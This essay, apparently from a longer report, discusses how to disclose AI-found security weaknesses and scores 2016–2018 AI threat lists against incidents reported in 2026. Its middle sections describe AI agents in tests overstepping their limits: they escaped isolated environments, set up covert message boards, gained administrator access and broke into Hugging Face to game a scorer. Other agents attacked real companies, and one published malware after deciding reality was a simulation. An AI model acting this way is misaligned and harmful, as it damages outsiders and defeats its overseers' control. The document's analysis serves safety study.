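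Next, the team removes whatever those readers don't need. For each detail, it can ask what a defender couldn't do without it. Readers of the drug study needed to know that the software could propose toxic molecules, but not how the company had set it up. In the HAWK case, code for the smallest version was enough to prove that the attack worked. If a detail helps both attackers and defenders, the team can send it privately to the defenders who would use it.

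Everyone involved in deciding whether to publish a weakness has an interest in the outcome. The person who found it wants credit, the affected company may want it kept quiet, and a government may want to use it. An AI company that announces what its model has broken is also advertising the model. The people deciding should therefore include at least one person who understands the subject and gains nothing from either choice.

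Separate teams that find the same weakness should also talk to each other before any of them publishes, because one publication is enough to reveal it. If five teams have found it and each independently has a 20% chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this problem in December by making a joint announcement.

A team that chooses secrecy also loses the readers who would have found its mistakes. This matters more as AI systems produce results faster than people can check them. Mythos Preview took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Threat lists are even harder to check because they often rest on judgement rather than proof. A company may spend years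 defending against a secret scenario that contains an impossible step.

Showing the full work to a few outsiders is a reasonable compromise. On 16 November Anthropic shared results about another kind of cryptography with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) said that the new attack needed vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach. The group recommended that people keep moving to the new standards. The assessment didn't prevent the confusion that week, but it gave people an independent judgement from experts who had seen the mathematics.

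CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are easy to leave out because they are dull to read about, but defenders with limited budgets need to know which safeguards survived a serious attempt. Attackers usually gain less from this information than from a working method.

The team should set a date to reconsider each decision to withhold material, because the reason for secrecy can disappear if the problem is fixed, someone else discovers it or the material leaks. While a document is withheld, the team can publish a one-way hash of it, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. When the team releases the document, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published.

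## How earlier lists compare with what happened

One advantage of publishing a threat list is that anyone can check it years later. Three lists are now old enough to check: Pistono and Yampolskiy's 2016 paper, Arizona State University's workshop booklet from February 2017, and a much longer report from February 2018.

### The 2018 report

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues tried to forecast how people would use AI to attack one another. The project began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and the 26 authors included academics, security researchers and three OpenAI staff. They considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years (until early 2023), and only cases in which somebody uses AI, or tampers with an AI system, to harm others' security. They left out accidents and mass unemployment.

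They reasoned from general properties of AI systems, which are cheap to run, easy to copy, sometimes better than people, and able to put distance between an attacker and a victim. They inferred that familiar attacks would become more common, that new ones would appear, and that attacks would become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

Email fraud illustrates the argument. A criminal can send one clumsy message to a million people and fool very few, or study each victim and fool a larger share, but reach only a handful a week. Software that does the research and the writing removes this trade-off. Researchers at the company ZeroFox had already built a program that wrote tailored tweets and got a high rate of clicks. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no public evidence that a real attacker had used AI. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expected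 attackers to do so within a year.

Some people also contributed to more than one of the three lists. Yampolskiy co-wrote both the 2016 paper and the 2018 report. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Dario Amodei all worked on the 2018 report and took part in the 2017 workshop. A threat's appearance on two of the lists is therefore weak evidence that it is real, because groups with members in common, like teams with the same training, tend to find the same threats.

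### The scoring rule

An entry is a *hit* if the event it describes had happened outside an experiment by 6 December 2026, or by the list's own deadline if that came earlier. If the entry predicts only an ability, the ability only has to exist. An entry is a *partial hit* if the central step happened, but for a different reason, on a different scale, after the deadline or only in an experiment. It is a *miss* if the deadline passed without anything like the event happening. It is *too vague to score* if two careful readers could disagree about whether the same event counts.

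This rule favors the lists. An entry without a deadline can never be counted as wrong, and none of the 2016 entries has one. The rule also gives full credit for predicting something that had already begun, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this was true of some of their scenarios.

| List | Entry | Deadline | By December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | An AI system hacks computers to gain computing power | None | AI agents hacked other organisations' computers, but to do well in tests | Partial hit |
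| 2016 | Developers connect a system to the internet without testing it | None | Models reached the internet by accident while developers were testing them | Partial hit |
| 2016 | A superintelligence reveals information hazards | None | Readers could disagree about what counts | Too vague |
| 2017 | Anyone can produce an email that reads as if a close friend wrote it | 2030 | Ordinary chatbots can do this from a few samples | Hit |
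| 2017 | Autonomous cyber weapons start to appear | Early 2032 | Agents ran an attack for days without human direction, but nobody had built them as a weapon | Partial hit |
| 2017 | A scheduler seizes its company's computing power | None | Agents took control of shared systems at OpenAI, but not to gain computing power | Partial hit |
| 2017 | Stealthy, personalised persuasion changes what large populations believe | None | Readers could disagree about whether a hidden influence caused a shift in opinion | Too vague |
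| 2017 | Defensive agents act on outsiders' computers after someone misconfigures the network | None | Attacking agents did so after a similar mistake | Partial hit |
| 2018 | AI finds unknown flaws in software and writes code to exploit them | Early 2023 | OpenAI's agents did this in 2026, with no criminal behind them | Partial hit |
| 2018 | Criminals use AI to build ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of devices | Early 2023 | Nothing on this scale | Miss |
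| 2018 | An assassin sends a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb to kill a minister | Early 2023 | No known case | Miss |

Of the nine entries that can be scored, seven came true if partial hits count, and one did if they don't. People who say an old list "came true" or failed have usually decided how to count partial hits without saying so. The table also can't show what share of all the entries came true, because specific entries are overrepresented and several were included because they resemble recent events.

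The two misses matter little because both come from short stories that Brundage and colleagues wrote as illustrations, with a warning that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts. Stories with that much detail were unlikely to happen as written.

The entry about information hazards shows why specific wording matters. Read generously, the entry could cover the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, but a strict reader could object that the models were working for their makers, who withheld the details.

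The email guess was too cautious. It was for thirteen years, but well before 2030 people could do the task with a chatbot and a few of a friend's old messages. This judgment is based on everyday use of chatbots, though, not on a trial in which people tried to tell their friends' emails from imitations. Agents also acquired most of the skills in the cyber weapons guess sooner than predicted. Two guesses are too few to establish a pattern, but both errors would leave defenders with less time than they planned for.

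### Persuasion that nobody notices

Arizona State University's booklet warned of systems that would learn from people's data how to influence them without anyone noticing. One example was an encyclopedia article whose text would differ slightly between colleagues and greatly between people from different countries or parties. The booklet also said that the owners of such a system might come to believe its propaganda.

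The entry is too vague to score. A successful campaign would hide the evidence, so if opinions shifted and nobody found the cause, readers could disagree about whether it was hidden persuasion or ordinary politics. The booklet also doesn't specify the size of the effect, so the entry would fit any shift, from one too small to measure to one that decides an election.

The 2018 report has a narrower entry, in which somebody sends personalised messages to people in closely contested districts to change how they vote. This entry includes a target and a purpose, but still no scale.

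An entry that people could score would name a topic, a period and a size of effect. Researchers could then compare people who used a secretly biased chatbot with people who used a neutral one and with people a chatbot had openly tried to persuade.

A defender who read the booklet in 2017 might have put most of their effort into detecting hidden bias. If open persuasion works at least as well, a propagandist can use that instead, and a search for hidden bias would miss it.

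### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

Many of the partial hits come from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in isolated environments that were meant to have no internet access, though they could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its customers' versions to measure what the models could do without them.

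The trouble had started in May, during training. One agent got a task that needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to break out through the package store and failed. A few days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the store for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found these notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used it to help them reach the internet.

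OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On 27 June an alert led staff to the board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and investigators found that agents had gained an administrator's powers over it. OpenAI took that copy of the store offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. Blocking attacks one at a time left other routes open. On 8 July agents built a new message board out of folder names, and by 9 July they were on the internet through a different flaw.

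Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used login details that users had left in public, along with flaws they found themselves, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, after an unrelated alert.

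OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for the answers online. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written after six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. About 700 agents attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built.

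Impossible tasks played a large part. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Removing impossible tasks would be a simple safeguard, although it is hard to know in advance which tasks are impossible and which are only very difficult.

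This is fairly close to the 2017 story of the scheduler. The contributors imagined engineers who set firm limits on a system's resources, and a system that got around them by gaining extra privileges or disguising its work as other tasks. OpenAI's agents repeatedly gained extra privileges in pursuit of a good score, but they sought access and information rather than computing power. In the story, the engineers have to switch off the servers by hand. OpenAI's staff instead removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, in the first hours of 20 July.

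Experts also disagree with the word "rogue", which many headlines used. "It's not gone rogue. Its way out of it was to cheat, basically," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Woodward is right that an AI could have done this without hostile aims, but Hugging Face's systems were broken into either way.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

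OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Someone who read a thousand transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of those six.

The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but it actually had access. Its task was to break into fictional computers, and it broke into real ones.

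The three models involved behaved differently. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped because of this.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Within about an hour, fifteen real systems had installed and run it, including one belonging to a security company, and Claude used that company's login details to go further. Early on, Claude had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026.

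An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best. It admits that this comparison is weak because each model faced a different situation. The operational explanation fits Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that its target was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, so the incidents might not have been discovered without the search.

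A short passage in the 2017 booklet comes closest to anticipating this. It describes agents that defend a "friendly" network and can move to new computers. If somebody misconfigures which computers are friendly, the agents spread to strangers' machines and act on them. Anthropic's agents were attacking rather than defending, and they did not copy themselves, but the mistake was much the same. In both cases the boundary was wrong and the agents had no reliable way to check it.

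More cases may emerge. In September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another incident, which OpenAI called a misalignment.

### The official response

The European Commission could respond under the European Union's AI Act, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported its first moves in October. The Commission asked both companies for more details, including whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

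The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when the incidents happened. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research.

In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the OpenAI incident as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on a government order. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report dangerous events only if they happened outside structured testing, so the bill as drafted would not have required OpenAI to report that incident.

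### Harms that the lists missed

The exemptions in both laws make sense if testing is the safe part of the work. The lists rest on the same assumption. Pistono and Yampolskiy warned against connecting a system to the internet before testing it. The 2017 scheduler behaves well in its test and causes trouble only after engineers deploy it. In 2026 the tests did the damage, because they combined a very capable model, reduced safeguards and an instruction to attack something. None of the three lists includes a safety test that harms outsiders.

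The earlier lists also mostly missed the possibility that an AI would mistake the real world for a simulation. Researchers usually worry about the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Mythos 5 did harm because it had argued itself out of the correct conclusion that its situation was real. The closest case is the booklet's cyber weapon, which tries to tell an enemy's training exercises from real war.

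Less dramatic harms were also easy to miss, because people who meet to imagine the worst tend to picture important victims. Pupils have used AI to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, which takes no budget, expertise or interest in power. The booklet mentions fakes that destroy people's reputations, but only while discussing elections, propaganda and identity theft.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

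The agents that attacked Hugging Face also helped one another cheat. Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that over time most of the messages shared information and ideas, mainly ways to cheat. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from the coordinator, directly or through other agents.

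This matters for testing because developers often examine one agent at a time. Suppose that each agent has an independent 2% chance of starting to cheat. A developer who tests a single agent will probably see nothing wrong. In a team of 50, the chance that at least one starts is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

and in a team of 256 it is over 99%. After that, what matters is how readily the others follow.

None of the lists described an agent that behaves well alone but starts to cheat because another agent got away with it. The 2017 booklet did describe machines sharing knowledge. Its examples were malicious programs that try out new attacks and pass what they learn to their copies, and "distributed coalitions of systems" that communicate to control populations.

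It is hard to say how often that happened in the Hugging Face attack. Some agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack lay outside their tasks. A few also risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments that gathered information for the group. But Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that found the board had usually been given an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat, so some might have cheated without encouragement. Researchers have to start with agents that rarely cheat alone if they want to separate contagion from a shared temptation.

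By OpenAI's account, training may have been another route. The research model behind most of the attack was being trained while the first message board existed. Training had rewarded some unauthorised cooperation, and the more serious kinds became much more common over one training run. OpenAI thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea when the later tests began. If so, closing the first board did not remove the habit, because the model had already learned it.

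### Did any entry lead to a safeguard?

A list can predict events well and still be useless if nobody acts on it. Crediting a list with a safeguard requires showing that the safeguard came after the list, that the people who built it were responding to the list, and, though this is very hard to show, that they would not have built it anyway.

The most promising case is OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2. Brundage and colleagues had recommended exploring whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, and whether developers should share some systems only through controlled access. A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full version until November, citing concern about malicious uses. Both the timing and the content fit the recommendations. But three of the report's authors, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, worked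 at OpenAI when the report appeared. They might have delayed GPT-2 even if they had never written down their worries. The report may have helped them persuade their colleagues, but an outsider cannot separate its influence from theirs.

The scheduler is a more discouraging case. The 2017 booklet included the question of what kinds of high-level monitoring and control might prevent such an accident, and Amodei was one of the four people on the team defending against it. Nine years later, the company he runs said that real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped reveal the live internet connection sooner. It would be unfair to blame one person, and the engineers who set up the tests may never have heard of the workshop. But a good entry can have no effect if, like this one, it ends up in a booklet for participants and nobody has the job of turning it into a requirement for the people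 who later build the systems.

It is also hard to tell whether a safeguard resulted from earlier writing about AI risk. OpenAI built its isolated test environment partly to prevent uncontrolled connections to the outside, so somebody had anticipated that threat, and Yampolskiy had written about confining dangerous AI in 2012. But software engineers routinely isolate untrusted programs, and would probably have isolated these agents without any help from the literature on AI risk.

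The changes since July are much easier to trace. OpenAI is adding overlapping layers of protection to its research computers and monitoring its agents' reasoning more closely. Anthropic is expanding its monitoring of test transcripts and checking its contractors more rigorously. Both companies describe these measures as responses to the incidents, and neither credits an earlier list. The Kill Switch Act is a partial exception because its draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside Hugging Face and OpenAI could have known of the attack. The booklet had suggested kill switches for cyber weapons in 2017, but the idea is too common to trace to one source.

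The record is also biased against lists that worked. If a safeguard prevents an attack, the list's entry for it looks like a wrong prediction. The ransomware epidemic described in the 2018 report may never have been likely, or better software updates may have stopped something like it. The absence of an epidemic fits both explanations. Companies could make such cases easier to judge by recording, for every new safeguard, which scenario prompted it and where that scenario came from.
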